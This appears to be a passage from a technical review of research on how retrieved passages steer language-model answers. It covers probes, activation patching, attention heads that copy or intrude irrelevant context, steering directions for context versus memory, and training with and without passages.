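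The limit on output length may also have lowered some scores. Every model had a limit of 64 tokens except gpt-oss-20b, which had 1,024 because it reasons before answering. Huq and colleagues scored the replies by searching them for a phrase that declined to answer or reported a conflict. A reply cut off before that phrase would presumably count as an answer, and a model whose replies were all cut off this way would also score 0.33. One of the four prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, which can easily use up 64 tokens.

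The experiments didn't include a longer token limit, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect can't explain all the results, because Qwen3-4B reached 0.80 within 64 tokens using two of the other prompts, and OLMo-3.1-32B did best with the reasoning prompt. But the one model with room to reason also had the highest prompted score, and a fair test would give the other instruction-tuned models the same room.

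The probe also had an advantage over the prompted models because it was trained on about 5,000 labelled cases that Huq and colleagues had built in the same way as the test cases. It could therefore learn patterns produced by the way the cases were built. Every conflicting case contains two nearly identical documents, so a probe could label it correctly by detecting the duplication, without detecting any disagreement. In the insufficient cases, all five documents came from other questions, so a mismatch in subject between the documents and the question may often have been enough to identify these cases.

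The word-frequency classifier can't rule this out, because it weighs each word separately and would miss both clues. Huq and colleagues also reworded the documents in 60 cases by translating them into another language and back. Two probes still scored 0.83 and 0.80, so they don't depend on the exact wording, but a reworded document and its reworded copy still largely match.

A stronger text classifier might have done much better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model stated it. The results use AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on hidden states reached 0.758 and a word-frequency classifier reached 0.641, but the probe did not beat a fine-tuned language model given the same text.

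Huq and colleagues' probes also transferred less well to natural examples than their accuracy suggests. Without further training, four probes reached an accuracy of 0.84–0.92 on RAGTruth, a collection of real model responses to retrieved text. This test had only two classes because RAGTruth has no labels for conflicting documents. The average F1, with both classes weighted equally, was only 0.63–0.65. For Qwen3-4B, an accuracy of 0.91 and an average F1 of 0.63 imply an F1 of about 0.3 on the rarer class.

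### Copying a hidden state from one prompt to another

Huq and colleagues used patching to test whether their chosen layer affects the model's behaviour. They inserted the hidden state from one case at the same layer while the model processed a case from another class. When they inserted a state from an insufficient or conflicting case into an answerable one, the probe's later readings matched the inserted class more than 70% of the time in instruction-tuned models. Inserting a state from an answerable case into other cases also shifted their readings.

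Using the same probe to choose the layer and score the result makes this test nearly circular. If researchers copy in a vector that the probe classifies as "insufficient", later layers build on that vector, so the probe will tend to classify them as "insufficient" too.

Huq and colleagues also let the patched models write replies, and 63–83% of these differed noticeably in wording from the unpatched models' replies. This is better evidence of an effect on behaviour, but different wording need not mean a change from answering to declining. The copied vector also carries whatever else the model had encoded at that position, including information about the other prompt's question. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that this hidden state influences the reply, but it does not show that the information about the documents is responsible. Huq and colleagues say that the signal can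 influence the text without fully explaining how the model writes it.

The researchers found a further sign that reading a model's internal states is different from influencing its behaviour. Probes usually worked best on the hidden states, but when the researchers added a vector to make models decline or report a conflict, the gains came mainly from changing the output of another component, the feed-forward block in each layer.

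The answers in this benchmark are made up, so the models cannot answer the questions correctly closed-book. The benchmark can therefore measure recognition and abstention, but not whether a passage makes a model lose an answer it would have got right without it.

### When a useless passage blocks a known answer

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, separated the questions a model could answer closed-book from those it couldn't. They tested three models on 200 questions from each of four question sets, giving the model one passage at a time. Random passages came from the search results for a different question. Gemma3-27B could answer 150 of the TriviaQA questions closed-book, and the table shows how its base and instruction-tuned versions handled these questions.

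| Version | Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Gold | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |

The random passage almost never led the instruction-tuned model to a wrong answer, but it stopped the model from giving the right one. Suppose a user asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the search component returns a passage about eel migration. The model correctly replies that the passage doesn't give the date, which shows that it recognised the passage as useless. Without the passage, it would have answered 12 February 1809. This is a second form of steering, in which the passage makes the model abstain when it knows the answer. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this,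 because the model has already recognised that the passage is useless.

Distracting passages did harm in both ways. They made the instruction-tuned model abstain on 61.8% of the questions and answer another 29.7% wrongly.

Whether the abstentions are errors depends on the instructions in the prompt. Yeh and Li print their prompts for grading answers and classifying documents, but not the one for answering the questions. If that prompt restricted the model to the documents, then abstaining was correct, and the base model kept answering because it had never learned to follow such instructions. If the prompt permitted answers from memory, the instruction-tuned model abstained when it should have answered. Comparing the two versions can't settle this, because instruction tuning could have taught the model either to follow a documents-only rule or to apply one that wasn't in the prompt.

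With distracting passages, Gemma's abstention rate is closer to the rate in *MisleadQA* with the strict instruction than without it. This hints that Gemma's prompt was restrictive, though the models and question formats differed. An instruction probably doesn't fully explain the result. With a random passage, the instruction-tuned Llama 4 abstained on 58.8% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer and 98.8% of those in PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts. It still answered 38.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so Gemma's 97.6% is extreme.

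The same tendency prevents many errors on questions that a model can't answer closed-book. On those TriviaQA questions, base Gemma gave a wrong answer 65.4% of the time when given a random passage, and instruction-tuned Gemma did so 1.9% of the time. The blocking also nearly disappears when the search finds a useful passage. With one gold passage and three random ones, instruction-tuned Gemma correctly answered 87.7% of the questions it knew, against 90.4% with the gold passage alone. Builders therefore have most reason to worry about searches that return nothing relevant.

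### What the shift in hidden states means

Yeh and Li explain the abstentions using the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Adding a random passage moved this state far from its position with no passage, often further than adding a distracting or gold passage did. The further it moved, the more often the model abstained. The base models showed much less of this movement. Yeh and Li conclude that models internally recognise uninformative text and shift into a refusal mode.

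But the final hidden state determines the first word of the reply, so a model about to write "The passage does not mention" must be in a different state from one about to write a date, whatever the reason. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this point about refusal probes in general, arguing that refusing is the model's own decision and a late hidden state therefore has to encode it. The shift that Yeh and Li found may mostly reflect that the model is about to abstain. This would also explain why the hidden states of the base models, which kept answering, shifted so little.

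The middle layers give better evidence of recognition, because they come before that decision is complete. In Llama 4, prompts with a random passage formed a separate group by about layer 23. Prompts with gold and distracting passages stayed mixed together until about layer 35, and never separated fully. This fits the behavioural finding that models wrongly answer from distracting passages much more often than from random ones. However, the grouping comes from two-dimensional plots, which leave out most of what the hidden states contain.

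Yeh and Li also trained probes, and the results show that a probe's high accuracy can mean little. A probe was at least 97% accurate at telling prompts with a random passage from prompts with no passage. But probes were also very accurate at telling prompts with a gold passage from prompts with none, because a probe only has to detect that a passage is present. To show that random passages have a larger effect than gold passages, Yeh and Li had to compare how far the hidden states lay from the probe's dividing line.

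### Signs of disagreement between sources

A model may also register that its passages contradict one another. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 examples covering six kinds of conflict, including false claims, facts that changed over time, opposing opinions, and several people with the same name. They paired each example with a version without the conflict and trained probes to tell the two apart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

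The probes' AUC rose above 0.85 in the middle and later layers for most kinds of conflict. The probes did worse on conflicts that no single sentence reveals. They did well at every layer on opposing opinions stated outright, but stayed near chance on news articles that differ in emphasis and choice of facts. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed similar trends.

These scores are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues made the conflict-free versions mostly by removing evidence. For a question about two people called Peter Cusack, for example, they kept only the passages about one of them. The prompts with a conflict were therefore usually longer and contained more passages, and a probe could use that difference. The near-chance result on news articles suggests that a probe couldn't always infer the label from length, though this may only be because articles vary so much in length. Replacing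 the conflicting passage with an agreeing one of the same length would have avoided the problem.

The same Llama model handled the conflicts badly. On questions about facts that changed over time, where the probes detected the conflict especially early, it answered only 19.5% correctly, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5. When Llama had to summarise passages about people with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the evidence's measured contribution to its summary. These examples contain about three passages on average, so an even share would be about a third. The first position still dominated after Yang and colleagues shuffled the passages, so the content of the first passage wasn't the reason.

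Yang and colleagues describe this as detecting conflicts but relying too much on earlier evidence. That is plausible, but detecting a disagreement is much easier than resolving it. A model can detect that two passages give different dates without identifying which date answers the question. In the summaries, every passage is legitimate, so a model that favours the first one isn't following a passage it recognised as unhelpful.

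Passages that contradict the model's own knowledge are closer to the gap between recognising a passage as irrelevant and following it, because the model has its own answer to fall back on. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports on probes trained to distinguish true statements from altered versions of them. The probes for three models were 97–98% accurate on new statements from the same source, and 80–89% accurate on three other question sets. Adding irrelevant text made the hidden states for the two groups harder to tell apart in a plot. If that holds more generally, a model may detect a false statement when it appears alone but miss it among several search results.

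These probes read each statement by itself, before the model answers anything, so they are closer to a separate judgment of a passage than to a measurement taken while the model answers. The study's system flags statements that contradict the model's memory to make the model follow them, which is the opposite of what a builder who wants to block false passages is trying to do.

### Information that the model may not use

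A probe is an outside classifier that extracts information from a model's hidden state, but the model's later layers may ignore that information. A model that reads a French passage about Lincoln almost certainly encodes that the passage is in French, and a probe could detect this with near-perfect accuracy, but the language needn't affect the date the model gives in its answer. Similarly, a model could encode that a passage is off topic because this helps it predict text in general, without using that information to decide how far to trust the passage.

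The choice of what to probe for also matters, because some properties are easy to read off the prompt. Yu and colleagues' weak probe for dangerous advice may have detected only such a property.

In other cases the information reaches the model's output logits but doesn't show in its written answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" already separated them with an AUC of 0.89. The logits favoured yes less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, but never enough to change the answer to no. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy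 from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

The same thing could happen with passages. Suppose a model's logit for starting an answer exceeds its logit for declining by 6 on average when the passage is useful, and by 2 when it isn't. The model answers in both cases, so its replies show no sign of recognition, but a probe easily separates useful passages from the others. A builder could fix this without a probe by having the model answer only when the difference between the two logits exceeds 4. Amiraz and colleagues compute their distracting-effect score from the model's output in roughly this way.

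Huq and colleagues compared their probes with written replies, not with the logits behind them, so some of the gap they found may come from a badly placed cut-off in turning logits into replies. In Villuri and colleagues' experiments, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 0.08 in the smallest model to less than 0.01 in one with 8 billion parameters. In larger models, probes may therefore reveal little that the logits don't.

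Two related studies suggest that the apparent value of hidden states can depend heavily on what they are compared with, although both studies predict whether an answer is correct rather than whether a passage is useful. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used information from the output. The AUC rose by less than 0.005 on one task and by 0.03–0.06 on another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states predicted correct answers better than simple features of the prompt did, by at most about 3 percentage points.

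None of the probe studies of retrieved passages reports how often a model changes its answer when the probe classifies the passage as unhelpful. That figure would directly measure the gap between what a model recognises and what steers its answer, without relying on the model's own statements about the passage. Measuring it would require questions the model can answer without a passage, as in Yeh and Li's experiment, and a probe result for each prompt, as in Huq and colleagues'.

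Even that figure wouldn't show whether the model uses the signal. Slobodkin and colleagues describe one way to find out, called erasure. Researchers change the hidden state just enough that no linear probe can recover the label from it, and then let the model answer. If its behaviour changes, the model was probably relying on something they removed. If it doesn't, the model may never have used the information the probe found, or may have had another copy of it in a form the erasure missed.

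## Evidence from altering internal components

To test whether an answer depends on the information a probe finds, researchers alter one component while the model processes a prompt, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a comparison that amounts to

effect = output with the component altered − output of the unaltered model

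Huq and colleagues used patching, which copies activations between prompts. Researchers also use ablation, which switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and masking, which stops an attention head from attending to certain words.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that attention weights don't reliably show which words matter to the output. It also notes that models have many redundant heads, so switching off a head may change little even if the model normally uses it. A large change can also mislead, because zeroing a component may simply damage the model. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads helps check for such damage.

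Most of these experiments report logits. Only the differences between logits affect the answer, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token's logit lead over another falls by 2.3, the ratio of its probability to the other's falls by a factor of e^2.3, or about 10.

### Words that gain score by being in the prompt

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe an effect they call contextual entrainment. A token that has appeared in the prompt gets a higher logit later on, even if it is irrelevant to the question. They put short texts in front of sentences for GPT-2 XL and four Llama models to complete. Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe", but after a sentence placing Iraq in Asia, it rates "Asia" as more likely.

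The effect also occurs with random words. Putting "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of mangoes raises the logit of "Promotion" as the answer. Such tokens usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100. Even at the top of both ranges, the probability is only 10%, so a random word will rarely become the answer.

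A statement's meaning affects how much it raises the logit of the word it supplies. In Llama-3.1-8B, false statements such as "Japan is in Africa", placed before a question about another country such as Greece, raised this logit by 4.72 on average, while true ones raised it by 3.70.

Text without the answer can also help. The same model completes "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian being the language of Russia, it outputs "Spanish". In general, related text raised the correct answer's logit, while unrelated text lowered it slightly in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

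To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads an on/off switch. They then trained the switches, leaving the model itself unchanged, to minimise roughly

logit(distractor) − logit(correct answer) + λ × (share of heads switched off)

The distractor is the answer to the added sentence, such as "Asia" in the example about Iraq. The last term keeps the number of heads small, and λ sets its weight. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows their effect on test questions the search had not used.

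| Heads | Added text | Correct answer's lead over the distractor (logits) | Distractor's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on | No | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| All on | Yes | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 off | No | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| 36 off | Yes | 13.20 | 1,290 |

With the heads switched off, the added text no longer moves the distractor near the top of the ranking, so these heads cause most of the effect. But the correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so for capital cities entrainment narrowed a very large lead without changing the answer. Entrainment is more likely to change the answer when the lead is small. For the inside colours of fruit, the correct answer's average lead with added text was only 0.97, and switching off 56 heads raised it to 11.16.

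### Whether the same heads copy every kind of fact

The search selected between 30 and 110 heads for each of 15 kinds of fact, and the sets differed. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested whether the sets were separate.

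One study used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" followed by "The capital of China is", covering 19 relations in four families. It kept the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts in which the added fact reduced the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. It then switched off sets of 80 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured recovery, the lead regained divided by the lead lost.

| Where the search found the 80 heads | Average recovery |
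|---|---|
| A mixture of all 19 relations | 1.46 |
| The relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
| A relation in a different family | 0.84 |
| Nowhere (random heads) | −0.09 |

Heads found on an unrelated relation undid most of the distractor's effect, which is good evidence for a shared mechanism. On average, a single-relation search also shared about 33 heads with the 80 found in the mixed search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi point out that 75 of those 80 heads turned up in at least one single-relation search, but this is weaker evidence because, with 19 searches, chance alone would produce about 63. Similar searches in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

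A recovery above 1 means that switching off the heads gave the correct answer a larger lead than it had without the distractor. In a less disruptive test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without the added fact. Recovery was 60%, which is probably a better estimate of how much of the effect passes through these heads.

Side effects depended on how the researchers chose the heads. Niu and colleagues reported losses of at most about 3 percentage points on arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks. But when Zheng and Shi switched off the 80 heads found on capital cities, the model ranked the correct token in its top three for 72.2% of ordinary facts, down from 82.9%. With the mixed set switched off, the share was 84.1%. However, switching off the mixed set lowered top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0% on a harder test that included learning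 made-up word pairs from examples in the prompt. Some of these heads evidently help the model use its prompt as well as copy from it.

### Germany's capital, after a sentence about computers

Entrainment explains why words from a passage score higher, but not why the correct answer's logit falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (*The Intrusion Pathway*, 2026) investigate that fall in five base models, using "The capital of Germany is" as their running example.

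| Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Kind of text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Gold | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Same relation, different country | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | One random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Random | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Random, longer | −2.3 |
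| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement does. The false statement is still more likely to cause a wrong answer, because it also promotes "Munich", while the sentence about computers doesn't mention another city. The averages over many facts show why the correct answer's logit can be misleading by itself. Below, "lead" means the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor.

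| Model | Short unrelated fact: logit | Short unrelated fact: lead | Unrelated paragraph: logit | Unrelated paragraph: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama and Mistral, a short unrelated fact lowered the scores of both the correct answer and its strongest competitor, so the correct answer lost little of its lead. In Qwen, the short fact helped. Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens did more harm, reducing the lead in every model and cutting the correct answer's odds against its strongest competitor by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5.

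Kukreja and colleagues trace the sentence about computers through the model. The feed-forward blocks add associated information at each word, and they do so as usual at "Germany". So the model still has its information about Germany, but it has also built up information about computers.

Some attention heads then copy words from the sentence to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. To check this, the researchers kept a head's attention fixed but replaced the information it read at one position with that of a different word, and the head's output moved towards the new word. Much of this copying depends on repeated patterns. If "A B" appears early in a prompt and "A" appears again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "B". When the researchers removed the first "A", only 7–26% of this effect remained. The remaining copying doesn't need a repeated pattern, and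 a sentence about computers would trigger this kind.

Other heads in the middle layers attend to likely answers. When the added text stated the answer in a matching sentence, ten of these heads gave it 19–27% of their attention, compared with only about 1% for unrelated text. But they select partly by type of answer, since they also attend strongly to a wrong city, even in a sentence unrelated to capitals. They would therefore mostly give little attention to a sentence about computers, but might attend to one about Madrid, or to one that gives Robert Todd Lincoln's date of birth when the question is about his father's.

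### Why selective reading does not protect the answer

Every attention head adds its output to the same running hidden state. If the selective heads ignore the sentence about computers, whatever other heads and earlier layers added because of it is still there.

To find heads that might do the damage, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head by

average of (attention to the added text × fall in the head's direct support for the correct answer)

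An attention head scores highly only if it attends to the added text and supports the correct answer less than it did without that text. The top scorers are called intrusion heads. When the added text is a sentence about computers and the correct answer is "Berlin", the information these heads take from the sentence raises the score of "computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the heads contribute less from the question. A head's attention adds up to 100%, so attending to the added sentence leaves less for other text, but this accounts for only part of the loss.

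This pattern is clearest in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. The direct support that its selected intrusion heads gave the correct answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of that came from what they read in the added text. In Llama and Mistral, the total fall was only 0.06 and 0.07. When the outputs of 20 intrusion heads were replaced with their outputs for the question alone, GPT-2 XL recovered 93% of the correct answer's lost logit after a short text, but Llama recovered only 24% and Mistral 18%. Most of the interference in the newer models must therefore involve other components too.

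### Repairs that keep or lose the benefit of gold passages

An ideal repair would undo the harm from the sentence about computers and keep the benefit of "Germany's capital city is Berlin." Kukreja and colleagues first replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the model, at the last position, with the head's output for the question alone. In four of the five models, this restored 41–90% of the logit the correct answer had lost, but it also removed 45–87% of the benefit of a gold passage. In Qwen, the fifth model, it removed 33% of that benefit and did not restore the loss from unrelated paragraphs.

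Just stopping the same middle-layer heads from reading the added text raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. By those layers, much of the interference has evidently reached the last position by other routes.

A narrower repair masks about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, so that the last position can't read the context through them. The researchers left out heads that are important for finding answers in gold passages. If *P* is the part of a head's output that comes from the context, *U* the rest, and *a* the share of its attention on the context, the mask changes the output from

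*P* + *U* to *U* ÷ (1 − *a*)

If the head gives 20% of its attention to the context, the mask removes that 20% and multiplies the rest by 1.25. Unlike replacing outputs, masking doesn't require a second run without the passage.

The mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text across two sets of arithmetic problems and two question sets with supporting passages. On HotpotQA, for example, eight unhelpful paragraphs lowered Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. Masking twenty heads, including some that also help with gold passages, recovered only about 30%. In the short-prompt tests, when a gold passage supplied the answer, the selective mask lowered the probability of a correct answer by only about 1–2% (relative), compared with 7–17% for masking the heads that specialise in gold passages.

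Recovery varied a lot around the 57% average. With four extra paragraphs on HotpotQA instead of eight, the mask left Llama's accuracy at 44% and lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%. The average also includes a 63% recovery on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. When Kukreja and colleagues compared all the repairs on the same conditions, the PubMedQA figure was 45%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

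It is also unclear how much of these gains the proposed mechanism explains. On the short prompts used to find the heads, a related mask barely changed the correct answer's probability in Llama and Qwen. Kukreja and colleagues don't report the effect of masking ten random heads on the four larger tasks, so part of the gain could come from making the model rely less on its context in general.

Someone building a retrieval system would also have to specify which positions the mask blocks. When a gold passage and an irrelevant one appeared together, masking both lowered the correct answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Masking only the irrelevant passage would avoid this, but a builder who knew which passage was irrelevant could delete it instead.

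Kukreja and colleagues also replaced the whole hidden state at the last position with its state from the same prompt without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. But in Llama they made the replacement at layer 30 of 32, where the hidden state already largely determines the next word, so the result gives little evidence of where in the model the error starts.

### A direction that sets reliance on context or memory

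In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a mechanism that controls how far a model relies on its context. They gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is London", and told them either to use it or to ignore it. After training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, they patched its attention outputs to find where the instruction took effect. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between Paris and London. The answers themselves seemed to enter later, around layer 24.

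They then learned a single direction *u* in the hidden state at layer 16. To set the model's reliance on context, they replaced the hidden state *h* with

*h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *c**u*

This replaces the component of *h* along *u* with a chosen amount *c*. The model tends to answer London when *c* = 6 and Paris when *c* = −6, even without an instruction in the prompt. The trained model gave both answers correctly for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction worked in the version without the extra training, which reached 73%, so the training probably did not create it. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

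These experiments show that researchers can control the choice by intervening, but not what the unaltered model uses to make it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, address this by varying how trustworthy a false claim sounds. For example, they pair a statement that the grass is definitely purple with an unverified rumour that it is. They computed a direction for stated authority as the difference between the average hidden states for authoritative and doubtful wording. For this they used only prompts whose claim was true, so the direction couldn't just represent a conflict with memory.

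In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times this difference to prompts with doubtful wording raised the share of answers that followed the context from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting three times the difference from prompts with authoritative wording lowered the share from 0.90 to 0.06. Both interventions are much larger than the shift that wording itself produces along this direction, so they show what a large shift can do but not how much the direction normally matters.

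Shih and colleagues therefore ran a more natural test, swapping only the component along this direction between the two prompts in each pair, at eight layers. They report that this closed 68% of the gap between authoritative and doubtful wording in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, compared with almost nothing for random directions. But their measure adds together the effects on both prompts, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. On average, each swap moved the answers only 34%, 28% and 15% of the way. The direction helps determine which source these models follow, but most of the wording's effect depends on something else or on more than one direction.

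The direction also depends on the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction derived from the colour questions closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one derived from the material questions.

A direction learned from facts about US states separated authoritative from doubtful wording almost perfectly in prompts about countries, and a direction learned from countries worked similarly for states. But swapping along the learned direction at any single layer changed the rate of following the context by at most 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other, while changing the wording itself shifted the rate by 0.45–0.49. This comparison may slightly understate the direction's effect, because the successful swaps on colours had used eight layers.

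When Shih and colleagues added redundant sentences to these prompts, the wording's effect on the answers fell to 0.12 for countries and 0.07 for states, although the model's hidden states still distinguished the two wordings almost perfectly. Generic padding had a similar effect. This resembles the recognition–steering gap, because the model still represented how reliable the claim was supposed to be, but this hardly affected its answers. However, the claims were false rather than irrelevant, and stated authority isn't the same as usefulness.

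### When the heads that find the answer pick the wrong passage

The selective heads themselves can fail with search results. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 20 documents, only one of which (the gold document) contained the answer. They looked for the heads that gave the most attention to the gold document while the model wrote its answer. When the model was right, the top head gave 29% of its attention to the gold document and 12.5% to the other document that received the most. When the model was wrong on a question it could answer from the gold document alone, those figures were 10.6% and 20.2%.

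Using labels to direct 20 of these attention heads towards the gold document raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, and directing them away from it lowered accuracy to 32%. The model scored 85% when the prompt contained only the gold document, so the extra attention probably does more than cancel the distraction from the other documents.

Real systems don't have these labels, so Zhu and colleagues trained vectors, called focus directions, that shift the heads' attention towards relevant text without using the labels. With the best setting, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. The extra attention came mostly from the start of the prompt, where heads tend to place surplus attention, rather than from the irrelevant documents. Applying the vectors more strongly also increased attention to irrelevant documents, and accuracy fell to 45.8%. On a benchmark of longer prompts, two milder settings lowered the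 same model's average on retrieval tasks from 63.0% to 62.1% and 60.3%.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) instead proposes adjusting attention in the lower layers, strengthening it among the words of the question and weakening it toward the retrieved text, so that the model processes the question before the passages can interfere. This fits Kukreja and colleagues' finding that the correct answer loses support from the question.

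### Copying and relevance on partly separate machinery

These experiments suggest how a model could recognise that a passage is irrelevant and still change its answer because of it. Some attention heads promote words because they are in the prompt, others respond to whether a passage fits the question, and both kinds add to the same hidden state.

The separation is only partial. In each model, three to six of the top twenty intrusion heads were also among the top twenty heads for using gold passages, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. Entrainment also depends on meaning, since false statements have more effect than true ones. None of Llama's top twenty intrusion heads were among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads for capital cities, but two random sets of those sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. Location is better evidence that the two sets differ,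 since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

The explanation also lacks a direct test, because none of these experiments measured whether the model had recognised a passage as unhelpful. Low attention from a head to a sentence does not necessarily mean that the model has recognised the sentence as irrelevant. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly without any passages, add passages that a probe identifies as unhelpful, and switch off the copying heads. If the explanation is right, the correct answers should return while the probe's readings stay the same.

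For now, the explanation fits random passages best. Distracting passages can also cause errors in the selective heads, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so with those passages the failure is partly one of recognition. The explanation also doesn't account for the instruction-tuned models that Yeh and Li studied, which mainly abstained when given random passages, because a higher score for the passage's words wouldn't produce a refusal.

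Most of the evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer completing a single short sentence, and much of it comes from base models. Kukreja and colleagues found similar rankings of intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, but masking ten heads hardly changed the correct answer's logit in either model. Larger models also respond to useless text, as Zhang and colleagues showed by testing GPT-5.5 with pseudo-words, but it is unknown whether similar heads are responsible. Outside researchers can't test this in closed models because they don't have access to the internal components.

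## Training experiments and the explanation from training data

One explanation for why models follow passages they recognise as irrelevant is their training data. When a training example includes a passage, the passage usually contains the answer, so using it lowers the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Few if any examples reward the model for ignoring a passage, so it can learn to recognise unhelpful passages without learning to ignore them when it answers.

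A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability *p* by following a useful passage, *m* by using its memory, and *u* by following an unhelpful passage. If a share *s* of the training passages is unhelpful, then

gain from using the useful passages = (1 − *s*)(*p* − *m*)

gain from setting the unhelpful ones aside = *s*(*m* − *u*)

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it follows a useful passage (*p* = 0.95), 40% when it answers without the passage (*m* = 0.40) and 5% when it follows an unhelpful one (*u* = 0.05). If every passage is useful, a model that always follows the passage scores 95%, and so does one that first checks whether the passage helps, so training does not favour checking. If a fifth of the passages are unhelpful, always following scores 77% and checking first scores 84%. This gain disappears when *m*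 is no higher than *u*, because ignoring an unhelpful passage then does not improve accuracy.

### Training on useful passages only

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. Only one model in each pair was also given relevant passages. The loss covered only the response, so that model was not trained to predict the passages.

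When the test questions came with passages, the models trained with context scored an average of 5.5 percentage points higher across 11 question sets than those trained without it. They also relied on the passages more. On Natural Questions, the context-trained Llama 3.1 gave its highest attention to the passage for 60.6% of its answer tokens. The figure was 23.6% for the version trained without context, which attended mostly to what it had already written. Attention is an unreliable guide to influence, but adding the passage also changed the context-trained model's hidden states much more. Their average similarity with and without the passage (where 1 means no change in direction) was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the other model.

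Some of the largest improvements came on passages that contradict real-world facts, where the passage's altered answer counts as correct. Llama 3.1's score on these rose from 60.7% to 72.3%. Lee and colleagues treat this as better grounding, but it also means that the model follows false passages more often.

Closed-book performance fell. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained further models on altered facts. Models trained without passages memorised the altered facts and forgot more of the original ones than models trained with supporting passages, which learned less of the new information. Models apparently memorise an answer less when a passage supplies it.

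The improvement also depends on computing the loss only on the model's response. When Llama 3.1 was trained to predict the text of the passages as well, its average score with passages fell from 61.5% to 55.9%, below the 57.7% of the model trained without passages. Including passages in training is therefore not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

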